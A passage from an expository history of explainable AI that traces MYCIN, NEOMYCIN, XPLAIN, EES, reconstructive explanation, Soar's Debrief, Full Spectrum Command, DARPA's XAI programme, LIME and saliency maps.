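The order of the rules themselves had no such purpose. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and a rule's number depended on when someone had entered it. Clancey called this order "completely arbitrary". In one consultation, MYCIN asked about alcoholism, then about hospital infection and two diseases of the throat and ear, and then about removal of the spleen. The first and last questions both concerned *Diplococcus*, but the three in between concerned other organisms. An accurate explanation of this sequence would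 have cited the rule numbers. A student who took the sequence as a model of medical reasoning would learn to switch from one organism to another and back.

### The steroids rule, level by level

Clancey's main example was Rule 543, which concerns corticosteroids, drugs that reduce inflammation but also weaken the immune system. In simplified form, its premise has four clauses:

- The infection is meningitis.
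- Only circumstantial evidence is available (the laboratory has not seen the organism).
- The meningitis is bacterial.
- The patient is receiving corticosteroids.

If all four are true, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas* (0.1).

In a printed consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. The user typed WHY three times. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed, then that this would help determine whether the patient had received corticosteroids, and finally that steroids mattered because of Rule 543. These replies accurately described MYCIN's goals, but they left out the advantage of asking the broad question first, which is that a "no" also answers the narrower questions about immunosuppression and steroids.

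Clancey placed the rule among the other knowledge a teacher would need in order to explain it:

| Level | What a teacher could tell a student |
|---|---|
| Strategy | When deciding which causes to consider, look for facts that widen the list. |
| Structure | Steroids are among the things that can make a patient a compromised host. In bacterial meningitis, a compromised host may have an unusual organism, and gram-negative rods are unusual causes. |
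| Rule | If the patient is taking steroids, suspect gram-negative rods. |
| Support | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. |

MYCIN had only the third level, and even there it listed three organisms without naming the category that unites them. The rule also mixed evidence with instructions about when to use it. Only the clause about steroids gives a reason to suspect these bacteria, and the other three clauses describe when that reason applies.

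The clause about circumstantial evidence reflected a further principle, that such evidence should count for less when the laboratory has seen an organism. Clancey and Letsinger point out in *NEOMYCIN* (1981) that MYCIN applied this principle through companion rules for those cases. The rule authors had built it into 40 pairs of rules without stating it anywhere.

### Reasons the experts could not give

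Clancey found that the experts did not have all the reasons behind MYCIN's rules in mind, so the programmers had not simply left them out. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not. Other justifications came so slowly and tentatively that the physicians clearly did not consciously go through them when using the rules.

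Clancey thought that most of MYCIN's rules were habits that had developed because they worked on ordinary cases, where the intermediate steps stay the same and nobody needs to think about them. This kind of compiled knowledge differs from a compiled program, which is translated from a readable original that still exists afterwards. Most of the rules, in his view, had no such original. He also thought that the causal theory behind a habit might be incomplete, or that the expert might never have learned it. He based this on working with a small number of physicians and gave no figures. If he was right, even a perfect record of an expert's conscious reasoning would lack many justifications.

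Students need justifications for the rules, if only to remember them, and a justification can serve that purpose without being true. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had discredited this explanation by the time Clancey wrote, but he still considered it a useful memory aid.

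A teacher giving the true explanation has to decide where to stop. Clancey's chain for tetracycline omits how chelation occurs and which molecules take part, and explaining these soon requires the theory of chemical bonds. He concluded that causal explanation has no natural lowest level. People are usually satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar. For example, most readers accept that tetracycline discolours teeth without asking why people dislike black teeth.

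Clancey therefore tried explaining rules through general ideas instead of the underlying chemistry. He used a simple outline of bacterial infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, reproduces and causes symptoms. A demonstration program related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to these steps. For the rule about alcoholism and *Diplococcus*, it printed that alcoholics can inhale secretions carrying organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that alcoholism weakens their resistance. Readers still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that blood can carry it from the lungs to the membranes around the brain, to follow this explanation.

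Programmers could have put these causal steps into MYCIN's rules, but Clancey thought this would make diagnosis worse. Physicians usually cannot observe how an organism entered the body. They often infer it after making the diagnosis, or use it to check that the diagnosis makes sense. A student who worked through every causal step on every patient would be slow. Clancey wanted to keep the short rules for solving problems and store the causal account separately to explain those rules.

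### NEOMYCIN's separate strategy

Clancey and Reed Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge base as a new program, NEOMYCIN. They needed many hours with the original rule authors to work out what the clauses were for. They also needed a description of how a good diagnostician proceeds, which they got in 1980 from Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher.

The researchers taped Beckett's classes. In one, he interrupted a student who was asking about the details of a sore throat and suggested starting with a couple of general questions. Elsewhere he warned against "leaving out the important things on top". This advice contained almost no medical terms, so Clancey thought a program could store it separately from facts about diseases. Beckett's best student followed the procedure he taught. Clancey treated this as proof that the approach could work but acknowledged that it might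 not suit every student.

NEOMYCIN stored the procedure as metarules, which are rules about how to use other rules and facts. Randall Davis had already given MYCIN some metarules, but they named particular diseases. Under one of them, if the patient had a pelvic abscess, MYCIN should try rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae before rules mentioning gram-positive rods. This order follows from the principle that common causes should come first and the fact that Enterobacteriaceae are the more common cause of pelvic infections. But the metarule included neither the principle nor the fact, so a student could not apply it to another disease.

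NEOMYCIN's metarules used general terms such as "cause" and "hypothesis". The medical facts were in a separate hierarchy that went from broad kinds of disorder down to specific diseases. One metarule was to pursue unusual causes if there were any. When the current hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looked up its unusual causes in the hierarchy, found gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*, and pursued each in turn.

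The new design also changed how a consultation began. MYCIN relied on its user to suspect an infection such as meningitis, whereas NEOMYCIN started from complaints such as headache and fever, which have many causes besides infection. A headache with a stiff neck could suggest meningitis immediately. The program then moved up the hierarchy to consider other broad kinds of disorder, such as cancer or injury, before moving down to specific diseases. If two candidate diseases differed in how they developed, another metarule made NEOMYCIN ask a question to distinguish them.

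### Two answers to WHY

*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) compares MYCIN's explanations with NEOMYCIN's. MYCIN asked whether a patient lived in a crowded environment. When the user typed WHY, it printed Rule 533, which would count crowding as weak evidence (0.2) for *Neisseria*. When the user typed WHY again, it printed the rule that directed the whole consultation, under which MYCIN gathered information about organisms and then chose a treatment.

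NEOMYCIN asked whether a patient had recently been in hospital. When asked WHY, it replied that it was completing the diagnostic information by looking generally into her medical history, and that there were useful general questions it had not yet asked. This answer names no bacterium and cites no medical rule, so a student could use the same approach with a patient with a different disease.

Like MYCIN, NEOMYCIN worked out its answers by moving up a chain of goals, but it cited the metarule that had started the current task instead of a medical rule. By late 1983 it had 74 metarules linking 30 tasks.

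The metarules were so general that a direct translation of one could be very hard to follow. When NEOMYCIN asked how severe a headache was, the abstract explanation was that it could request a datum that was "a characterizing feature of the recent finding" under consideration. The concrete explanation was that severity is a characterizing feature of headache.

NEOMYCIN gave the concrete explanation by default and the abstract one on request. It filled in the details from a record of each task and what the task was about. For example, it asked about fever and about a history of granulomas (small clumps of inflamed tissue) as part of the same task, testing a hypothesis. The explanations differed because the hypothesis was infection in the first case and tuberculosis in the second. NEOMYCIN also changed its vocabulary to suit the user. If a finding "triggers" a disease in a metarule, the explanation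 for a medical expert described the two as strongly associated.

These changes did not make the explanations useful to everyone. In trials, Hasling and colleagues found that people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate the strategy, though they gave no numbers. Still, Clancey often lacked the medical knowledge to solve the cases Beckett presented to him, but knowing the procedure let him ask sensible questions, such as which causes were common and which were serious. A general strategy can apparently show beginners what they need to find out, even if they cannot yet follow a diagnosis.

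NEOMYCIN's explanation facility also had gaps, as it could not explain why the metarules were in a particular order or what justified them. When the researchers tried to improve it, they found that the metarules used different names for the same kind of thing, with nothing to connect them. Clancey remarked that there was "apparently no end to this criticism". He had also focused on strategy and structure, partly to avoid what he called the "bottomless pit" of support explanations, so NEOMYCIN left largely unanswered why a rule is correct, the question that had puzzled him about tetracycline.

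### Whose knowledge the rules contained

In the 1970s Clancey labelled his printout of MYCIN's rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993 he thought a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". The original label implied that the rules were knowledge that programmers moved from an expert's head into a machine and then into a student. By then he saw the rules as a model that physicians and programmers had built together for a particular purpose.

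Clancey still thought the division into strategy, structure and support was sound, but he had changed his mind about justification. He had once regarded it as objective documentation of why a rule was true. He now preferred to record why the designers had chosen a rule, including what had been wrong with the version it replaced. Such a record would help people improve the model when circumstances changed.

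He also wanted students to learn what a model left out. For NEOMYCIN's hierarchy of diseases, they would ask who had devised the categories, how experts settled disagreements about them, and when the categories were misleading. If he had thought this way in 1975, he wrote, he would have given MYCIN to medical students before building GUIDON. After showing them cases it handled well, he would have challenged them to find patients in the clinic on whom it failed and explain why.

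## XPLAIN: recording why a program was written as it was

Ten years before Clancey called for a record of why designers had chosen each rule, *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) described a system that produced one automatically. Swartout had built it as a doctoral student at MIT to improve a program that advised physicians on digitalis, a group of drugs originally derived from the foxglove. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, and at the time it was one of the most commonly prescribed drugs in the United States. But a helpful dose is close to a harmful one, and patients vary widely in how sensitive they are.

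The program, the Digitalis Advisor, was the work of Pauker, Silverman and Gorry, the same Gorry whose essay had influenced MYCIN's builders. It checked for anything that might make a patient unusually sensitive to the drug and, if it found something, lowered the dose in advance. Once the patient had taken some, the physician reported the effects and the program adjusted the next dose. Swartout later added an explanation facility that translated the program's code and its trace into English.

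### What users asked

In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows (physicians in specialist training) run the Digitalis Advisor and ask questions aloud. He answered them himself and taped the conversations. He did not formally analyze the transcripts, but they suggested three main types of question.

Some questions were about methods. One user asked how the program had calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body, which was lower than expected. Other questions were about reasons, such as why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. Users were also unsure what some terms meant. One user hesitated when asked whether a patient's kidney function was stable, because it was abnormal but not changing. Swartout confirmed that this counted as stable.

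The program could describe its methods, but it could not have given the reason about surgery. If it asked for the blood calcium level and the user typed "why?", it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. Like MYCIN's answers, this showed where the question fit in the program's plan but did not explain what calcium has to do with digitalis.

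The program's account of a whole step was longer but not much clearer. For a patient with myxedema, a disease of the thyroid gland, it reported roughly the following:

- It asked about myxedema, and the user replied that it was present.
- It added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions".
- It removed myxedema from the "degradable conditions".
- It set the "factor of reduction due to myxedema" to 0.67.
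- It added myxedema to the "reasons of reduction".

The factor of 0.67 is the only hint that the program will lower the dose. The changes to the three lists keep records the program needed to report later why it had reduced the dose. A physician would remember the reasons without effort, but a programmer has to write code to record them, and the explanation facility translated whatever was in the code. Swartout thought these steps were more likely to confuse physicians than enlighten them.

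### Why the reasons were missing

The programmers used their knowledge of why calcium mattered to decide what the code should do, but the finished code ran correctly without that knowledge. Swartout said the reasoning had been "compiled out". Clancey had found the same kind of compiled knowledge in MYCIN's rules, but Swartout concentrated on the writing of the program, when the reasons were lost.

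Someone could have supplied the missing reasons as canned text, like the paragraph about botulism in the jar program, but such text can become false when the code changes. The Digitalis Advisor originally cut the dose by a fixed percentage if the patient's potassium was below a threshold. A later version varied the cut according to how low the potassium was. The program would have kept displaying a stored paragraph about the fixed cut until somebody rewrote it.

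Canned text also requires programmers to anticipate every question, which Swartout considered nearly impossible for a large system. And because a computer handles all stored paragraphs in much the same way, it cannot use the text to point out that two explanations are similar.

Swartout's solution was to have the computer write the advisor, starting from the medical reasons, and record how it did so.

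### How XPLAIN wrote the advisor

The part of XPLAIN that wrote code was an automatic programmer called the Writer. It drew on two separate stores of knowledge. One was the domain model, which contained facts about causes and effects. The facts needed for this example are:

- Low potassium in the blood increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker.
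- High calcium in the blood also increases automaticity.
- So does a higher level of digitalis.
- Increased automaticity may lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

None of these facts tells a physician what to do. Swartout compared them to what medical students learn in class in their first two years, before they spend two more years watching experienced physicians at work. The equivalent of that practical training was the other store, a set of domain principles. The principle for this example is common sense: if something makes a drug's harmful effects worse, give less of the drug to patients who have it. In simplified form, it has three parts:

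| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Anticipate drug toxicity. |
| Domain rationale | A *finding* causes a *dangerous deviation*, and an increased level of the *drug* causes it too. |
| Prototype method | If the *finding* exists, reduce the dose of the *drug*. Otherwise, maintain the dose. |

The words in italics are blanks that the Writer fills in. Since the principle mentions neither digitalis nor potassium, it could be used for other drugs if someone supplied a different domain model.

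The Writer got from this principle to working code as follows:

1. It started with the goal "administer digitalis" and divided it into more specific goals. One was to anticipate digitalis toxicity.
2. It looked for a principle with a matching goal, found the one above, and filled in digitalis as the drug.
3. It searched the domain model for findings that fitted the rationale. Low potassium fitted, because both low potassium and extra digitalis increase automaticity and so can lead to ventricular fibrillation. High calcium fitted for the same reason.
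4. It made a copy of the prototype method for each finding. The copy for potassium said to reduce the dose of digitalis if potassium was low and otherwise to maintain it.
5. Each copy contained further goals, such as determining whether potassium was low. The Writer refined these in turn until it reached operations built into the computer, such as multiplication.

The two copies did not specify what to do for a patient with both low potassium and high calcium. The Writer used another principle to run the checks one after the other, passing the reduced dose from the first to the second. Before using this principle, it had to confirm that having both findings was worse than having one, and that neither caused the other. If one did, the program would reduce the dose twice for one underlying problem. Finally, the Writer had to choose multiplication to reduce the dose, because repeated subtraction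 could produce a dose below zero.

In one printed example, the patient's calcium was 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplied a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. If low potassium called for the same factor, a patient with both findings would receive 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16.

As it worked, the Writer built a refinement structure, a tree with "administer digitalis" at the top, increasingly specific goals below it, and the operations of the finished advisor at the bottom. It also saved the facts that had matched each rationale. Unlike MYCIN's history tree, which traced one consultation, the refinement structure traced how the program was written and was complete before any physician used the advisor.

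### The answer about potassium

When the new advisor asked for a patient's potassium level and the user typed "why?", XPLAIN found the current step in the refinement structure and assembled an answer from the material around it:

| Material | What the user learned |
|---|---|
| The goal above the current step | The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity. |
| The domain rationale, with its blanks filled | Low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation. Extra digitalis also increases automaticity. |
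| The prototype method, with its blanks filled | If potassium is low, the system therefore reduces the dose. |

The middle row is the justification that the old program could not give. If the user then asked why the advisor requested the calcium level, the answer was shorter because XPLAIN had a record of what it had already explained. It left out ventricular fibrillation and stated that calcium worked in the same way as potassium.

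XPLAIN could also describe its general approach. When asked how it checked for sensitivities, the old program listed the things it checked, such as calcium, potassium and age. XPLAIN could instead put the domain principle into words, which explained what qualified something for the list.

To deal with the record keeping, Swartout labelled steps in the prototype methods by who would want to read about them. XPLAIN omitted steps labelled for programmers when it answered physicians, but could include them for someone maintaining the program. A single label on a principle covered all the code the Writer generated from it.

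Swartout attributed the better answers mainly to the refinement structure, since the routines that produced the English differed little from the old ones. The structure also kept explanations from falling out of step with the code, as canned text can. To change the advisor's treatment of potassium, a programmer would change the domain model or a principle and run the Writer again, which would update the code and the explanation together.

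This guarantees that the justification matches the code, but not that the justification is true. If the domain model contained a false statement about potassium, the Writer would produce faulty code and XPLAIN would produce a fluent justification for it. Still, having to state the reasons exposed at least one mistake. The old program treated myxedema as a sensitivity, like high calcium, and its trace reported every step accurately without revealing the error. When Swartout tried to fit myxedema into the new system, it failed the test for combining reductions, because its effect did not add to the others in the required way. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys but does not make patients more sensitive to it, so it belonged in the calculation of how long the drug stays in the body.

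XPLAIN covered major parts of the Digitalis Advisor but not the routines for judging whether a patient was improving. The developer supplied any numerical constants the Writer needed, so XPLAIN could explain to a physician why the dose was reduced but apparently not why it was reduced by a fifth. It also could not explain the tests for combining reductions, although Swartout acknowledged that whether two effects add up is a medical question.

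It also could not tell users how much a recommendation mattered. If the advisor recommended at 11 p.m. that the patient take a dose in three hours, a physician who followed the advice exactly would have to wake the patient at 2 a.m. Digitalis stays in the body so long that a few hours make little difference, but the explanation would not have included this fact. Swartout published the old and new answers for readers to compare, but reported no trial of the new ones with physicians.

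### Was automatic programming too hard?

Swartout noted that his method seemed an excessive way to get better explanations, because getting a computer to write programs was a difficult research problem. He had originally thought so himself and had planned to write the refinement structures by hand.

Swartout changed his mind when he saw what those structures would have to contain. To explain a program from an understanding of it, the computer needs the medical facts, the principles, and the links between them and the code, all in a form it can use. He argued that once it has these, writing the code automatically is not much harder, because the main difficulty in both tasks is representing the knowledge.

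He presented this as a suspicion, and in 1981 he wrote that it "still awaits a final resolution". XPLAIN could not settle it, because Swartout had deliberately left out several hard parts of automatic programming, such as recovering from dead ends and making the code efficient. The test was also small, covering only parts of one program that gave advice on one group of drugs. But his reply undermines the hope that some other method could produce good justifications with less work.

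One alternative would be to infer the reasons for a program from its finished code. Swartout saw the attraction, since this could in principle explain any program, even one written without explanation in mind. But the analysis would need much the same facts and principles as XPLAIN, and a piece of code might still fit more than one set of reasons. XPLAIN avoided this ambiguity by recording the reasons as it used them.

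### Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout moved to the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California, where he and his colleagues extended the method in a framework called Explainable Expert Systems (EES). The US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the project. In its final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris criticises conventional expert systems for mixing different kinds of knowledge in the same rules and keeping no record of their design. She also objects that their explanations came from fixed templates or canned text, which left no way to clear up a misunderstanding.

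The researchers demonstrated EES with a program that suggested improvements to other people's LISP code. One suggestion was to replace the command SETQ with SETF. A conventional expert system would have contained a rule for this replacement. EES derived the suggestion from the general principle that, to improve a characteristic of a program, one should apply changes that improve that characteristic.

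Suppose the user wants code that is easier to maintain. EES had no plan for applying "transformations that enhance maintainability", so its program writer reworded the goal using definitions in the domain model. The domain model defined a change as improving maintainability if the new command has a more general use than the old one. Replacing SETQ with SETF meets this definition because SETQ can assign values only to simple variables, while SETF can also assign them to many other kinds of storage location. The program writer saved each rewording in a design history, which was EES's version of the refinement structure.

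The design history changed how EES answered a second "why?". In a sample conversation, EES first said that it was trying to make the program easier to maintain and that replacing SETQ with SETF would do so. MYCIN would have treated a second "why?" as a question about the next goal up. EES treated it as a question about what it had just said, and explained why the replacement makes a program easier to maintain. When the user asked what a "generalized variable" was, EES gave a definition, and when the user then typed "Huh?", it gave an example. To answer these follow-ups, EES kept a second record, of what each part of an explanation was meant to achieve. This let it handle some of the confusion about terms that Swartout had heard in 1979 and that XPLAIN did not address.

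Paris concedes that some programmers would deny that SETF makes code easier to maintain. The justification is useful to them too, because they can see that the advice is based on equating "more general" with "easier to maintain" and can reject it for that reason.

### An explanation that need not follow the trace

XPLAIN and EES both required developers to build an expert system in a special way from the beginning. Even then, the explanations might not suit the system's users. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, called XPLAIN's explanations excellent but thought they best suited knowledge engineers, who build expert systems.

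In *Reconstructive Explanation*, Wick and William Thompson (1989) proposed leaving the expert system alone and having a separate reasoner explain its conclusions. They treated explaining as a complex problem in its own right, and argued that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the original reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. After the expert system had finished, their explainer, Rex, took the data and the conclusion and built a new chain of causes from the data to the conclusion.

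Wick distinguished the "line of reasoning", which the expert system follows, from the "line of explanation", which the explainer puts together. The explainer looks for plausible connections between the parts of the reasoning it can observe. If the expert system's method is too complicated for a user, the explainer can substitute a simpler one. Wick pointed out that human experts do something similar when asked how they solved a problem, because they remember only part of it and fill the gaps with other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. He suggested that this freedom might partly account for the quality of human explanations.

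Myxedema shows how a reconstructive explainer could make explanations clearer. Suppose someone had attached one with good medical knowledge to the old Digitalis Advisor. If a physician asked why the dose was low, the explainer could have answered that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the patient needs less of it, without mentioning "degradable conditions". This answer is clear and medically correct, and it supports the advice to lower the dose.

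But the program lowered the dose because it had classed myxedema with the sensitivities, and it applied a factor of 0.67 without considering the kidneys. The reconstructed answer would have been unfaithful and would have hidden the mistake that Swartout found. It would also have given a physician good reason to expect the program to account for anything else that slowed the removal of the drug, which it might not have done.

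Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A physician deciding about one patient mainly needs to know whether the advice is sound, and an independent argument for it may be more useful than the program's own. Reconstruction can even serve as a check, since, as Wick noted, trying to justify a rule might turn up exceptions that the system had missed. But anyone who has to repair the program, or decide whether to rely on it for the next patient, needs to know how it actually reached its conclusion. Southwick warned that some explanations make users feel happy with a conclusion without giving them what they need to refute it. A reconstructed explanation is particularly prone to this, because the explainer starts from the conclusion and looks for a convincing way to reach it.

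Swartout had considered a more cautious way to simplify, based on what he called the "white lies" teachers sometimes tell, which are wrong but close enough to the truth to prepare students for it. He suggested that XPLAIN could do the same by keeping old versions of a program. A user could first read that the advisor cut the dose by a fixed amount when potassium was low, as it once had, and then learn about the sliding reduction that replaced this. The Writer would record the differences between the two versions, so XPLAIN could always correct the simple account. A reader of a reconstructed explanation can correct it only if the original trace is still available.

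## Soar agents and the DARPA programme: how explainable AI got its name

Agents built with Soar write new rules for themselves as they work, whereas XPLAIN finished writing its advisor before any physician used it. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed design for an agent's memory, decision-making and learning to which developers add the knowledge for each task. It dates from the early 1980s, and developers have used it for robots, computer games and military simulations. The name "explainable AI" came from work on military simulations, where researchers wanted computer-controlled pilots and soldiers to explain what they had done.

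### How Soar turns deliberation into a rule

A Soar agent keeps its goals, perceptions and intermediate results in working memory. If-then rules, called productions, respond to its contents. As Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, the agent chooses between operators rather than between rules. Operators are possible actions, such as driving forward or adding two numbers. Some rules propose operators and others create preferences among them. A fixed procedure then picks one operator, and further rules carry it out.

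Suppose a robot has to reach a distant room. Its rules propose a move into each adjacent room, but none ranks one move above another. Soar responds to this impasse by creating a substate, a separate workspace in which the robot can use the same mechanisms to work on the choice. It might simulate each move and compare how close they would bring it to the goal. Once this produces a preference, the robot moves and Soar deletes the rest of the substate.

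Soar also learns a rule from the episode by a process called chunking, which was already in the version Laird (1986) documented in *Soar User's Manual*. Soar starts from the result, finds the rule that produced it, and identifies the facts that rule tested. A fact from outside the substate becomes a condition of the new rule. If a fact arose inside the substate, Soar goes back to the rule that created it and repeats the procedure. The result becomes the new rule's action. In a similar situation, this rule, called a chunk, supplies the answer without an impasse.

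The manual page for Soar's *explain* command shows a chunk from a simulated gripper that stacks blocks. Five rule firings went into it. In simplified form, it reads:

- If the current operator is to pick up a block, the block has nothing on top of it, and the gripper is raised, empty and above something else,
- then command the gripper to move above the block.

The chunk works without the five steps that led to it, so it is compiled knowledge, like the habits Clancey found in physicians. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, another part of the Soar manual, reports that in some agents one chunk replaces hundreds of rule firings.

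A Soar developer who turns on recording in advance can recover the missing steps with the explain command, browsing the rule firings behind a chunk one at a time and seeing where each fact came from. The record does not include people's reasons for writing the rules. For example, one of the five rules requires the gripper to be raised, presumably so that it doesn't knock over other blocks, but that reason would not be in the record.

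Better records also improved learning. Older versions of Soar kept only the particular values that rules had matched, so an agent doing subtraction would learn a rule that applied only to taking 7 from 0 when the next two digits to the left were 0 and 5. Newer versions also record which parts of a rule were variables and what limits applied to them, so the agent learns rules that work for other digits. It now learns 8 rules instead of 1,263.

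### Debrief: questioning a simulated pilot

TacAir-Soar, an agent built in the early 1990s, flew simulated fighter aircraft. Military users wanted to check that it behaved as a human pilot would, but this was hard to judge from outside because its actions depended on its internal representation of the situation at each moment. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) described Debrief, a program that allowed the simulated pilot to be debriefed after a mission, as human pilots are.

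Johnson worked at the institute where Swartout's group had built Explainable Expert Systems, and he shared that group's objections to rule traces. But he thought methods like NEOMYCIN's and XPLAIN's would be hard to apply to an agent that had to perceive, plan and react under severe time pressure, when researchers were still working out how to represent a pilot's knowledge. Debrief also could not simply read the agent's rules. Soar's designers had prevented agents from inspecting their own productions, because people have trouble introspecting on their memories.

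Debrief therefore found reasons by experiment. In Johnson's example, the agent is on patrol when an unidentified aircraft appears on its radar. A surveillance plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the agent shoots it down. Afterwards the user selects the line "I started using my weapons" from a summary of the mission and asks for an explanation. Debrief then does the following:

1. It recalls the situation. During the flight it had saved the important events and the changes in working memory that went with them, as several hundred chunks. A full trace would have contained more than 6,000 rule firings.
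2. It replays the decision. Debrief gives the agent's own decision-making rules a copy of the recalled situation, disconnected from the flight simulator, and checks that they choose to use weapons again.
3. It varies the facts, removing them one at a time and running the decision again. If the agent now chooses something else, the missing fact mattered.

Debrief needed seven of these altered replays to explain the decision to use weapons. It needed so few because each replay produced a chunk, which then settled any variation that made no difference. Debrief identified the critical facts, including that the aircraft was known to be hostile, that the rules of engagement allowed an attack, and that the agent had chosen its interception path. It also reported that the agent might have flown closer if things had been slightly different.

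The user could then ask why the agent believed that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief ran the same kind of experiment on that belief and answered that the aircraft was hostile, that electronic equipment had identified it, and that the surveillance plane had confirmed this.

Because Debrief reran the real decision process, its answers were more likely to be faithful than those of Rex, which built its own argument for a conclusion. They could still be wrong. Debrief saved the situation only after the agent had chosen an operator, and the operator might already have changed something, so Debrief sometimes had to estimate the earlier state. It could also miss that a decision depended on the absence of a fact, unless the programmers had marked the absence explicitly. Removing facts one at a time can also hide a reason, because if either of two facts would have been enough, removing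 one changes nothing and neither appears to matter.

Johnson showed the explanations to US Naval Reserve fighter pilots and reported, without giving figures, that they found them extremely helpful for checking the agent. The pilots also asked about the agent's beliefs, which led him to add explanations of those. Debrief's English was clumsy, but the pilots cared more about how the agent was thinking. Although Debrief contained no justification for the tactics, the pilots could judge for themselves whether the agent's reasons were good.

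### Full Spectrum Command

The name came ten years later, with a much simpler system. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) described the explanation feature of Full Spectrum Command, a computer game the US Army used to train infantry captains. They called the feature "Explainable AI", or XAI, and later researchers credited them with coining the term.

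The trainee commands about 120 simulated soldiers. When the trainee gives an order to clear a building, several levels of software divide the platoon into smaller units and the job into smaller tasks. One squad secures the perimeter while others prepare to assault the building, floor by floor and room by room. Because so much happens between an order and a soldier's movements, trainees might conclude that their orders had little effect, or blame the software for their own mistakes.

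The game therefore logged five kinds of event, each with the time:

- a shot, with its range, chance of hitting and effect
- the creation of a unit
- a change to a unit
- the assignment of a task
- a change in a task's status

A mission produced thousands or tens of thousands of these records. In the review afterwards, the trainee could replay the mission, click on a soldier and choose from a menu of five questions about the soldier's platoon. The questions covered its mission, the mission's status, how the platoon was organised, how many soldiers it had and how much ammunition was left. In one sample answer, 2nd platoon's mission was to clear a building in two steps: securing the perimeter and assaulting the building.

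The first system to carry the name "explainable AI" could explain less than MYCIN, because none of the questions a trainee could ask it began with "why". A trainee could not find out why the perimeter came first, for example, because the programmers had written the order of the steps into the task without the reason for it. Unlike Debrief, the system also ran no experiments. Van Lent and colleagues recognised that the problem was an old one, and cited MYCIN, Debrief and Explainable Expert Systems. They proposed a solution much like Swartout's, in which a planner would work out tasks from first principles.

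Early versions of the game also answered questions about squads and smaller teams. Van Lent and colleagues removed these answers, partly to keep captains' attention on platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Swartout's explanations had also revealed faults, in the case of myxedema, but this time the developers removed the explanations. When the Army evaluated the game in 2003, 60 per cent of the soldiers said it had high training value, but the results did not cover the explanations.

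### DARPA takes up the name

In August 2016, DARPA, which had funded Explainable Expert Systems, invited proposals for a research programme on learned systems. The programme's goal, set out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), was to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The intended user might be an intelligence analyst deciding which of a program's alerts to pursue, or an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. MYCIN's builders had hoped that explanations would persuade physicians to accept good advice. DARPA wanted trust to be appropriate, so users also had to know when a system was likely to fail.

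The programme ran from May 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because of this interest in psychology. DARPA expected more accurate systems to be harder to explain, with neural networks the most accurate and the hardest to explain, and hoped that three families of technique would reduce this trade-off.

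Deep explanation meant changing a neural network or its training so it learned features people could recognise, or training a second network to describe the first one's decisions. Interpretable models were learned models with a readable structure, such as lists of rules. Model induction meant experimenting on a finished system from outside to infer a simpler model of it.

Two of these families allowed explanations that were largely independent of the original computation. DARPA suggested that the second network could generate explanations without identifying the features the first had used, and that model induction might use storytelling to "rationalize" a system's reasoning. Rex had taken a similar approach.

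### LIME and saliency maps

DARPA's example of model induction was LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin had published earlier in 2016. LIME builds a surrogate that has to imitate a network only near one particular case. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a simple formula to the outputs. The formula adds up one contribution for each part of the input. LIME chooses the contributions to make this total as small as possible:

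sum over all copies of closeness × (network's output − formula's output)²

LIME gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It also limits the number of terms in the formula so that people can read it.

Take a made-up network that reads the label on a jar, "beans in vinegar", and gives the probability that the jar needs a pressure canner. LIME deletes words and records the results:

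| Words kept | Network's output |
|---|---|
| beans, vinegar | 0.2 |
| beans | 0.9 |
| vinegar | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.8 |

If each word counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the formula 0.8 + 0.1 × beans − 0.7 × vinegar fits all four results exactly. LIME would report that "vinegar" counted heavily against pressure canning and "beans" slightly in favour. The formula would be the same whether the network had learned that vinegar makes the food acidic, as a cook might assume, or that labels with the word "vinegar" usually went with boiling water.

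Saliency maps do a similar job for images by colouring each pixel according to how much it affected the network's output. The simplest kind uses the calculation behind gradient descent, but measures how the output would respond to a small change in each input instead of each weight. For the single unit described earlier, which computed 0.6 × pH − 0.1 × temperature, the sensitivities are 0.6 for pH and −0.1 for temperature. A map usually ignores the minus sign and shows pH as six times as important as temperature.

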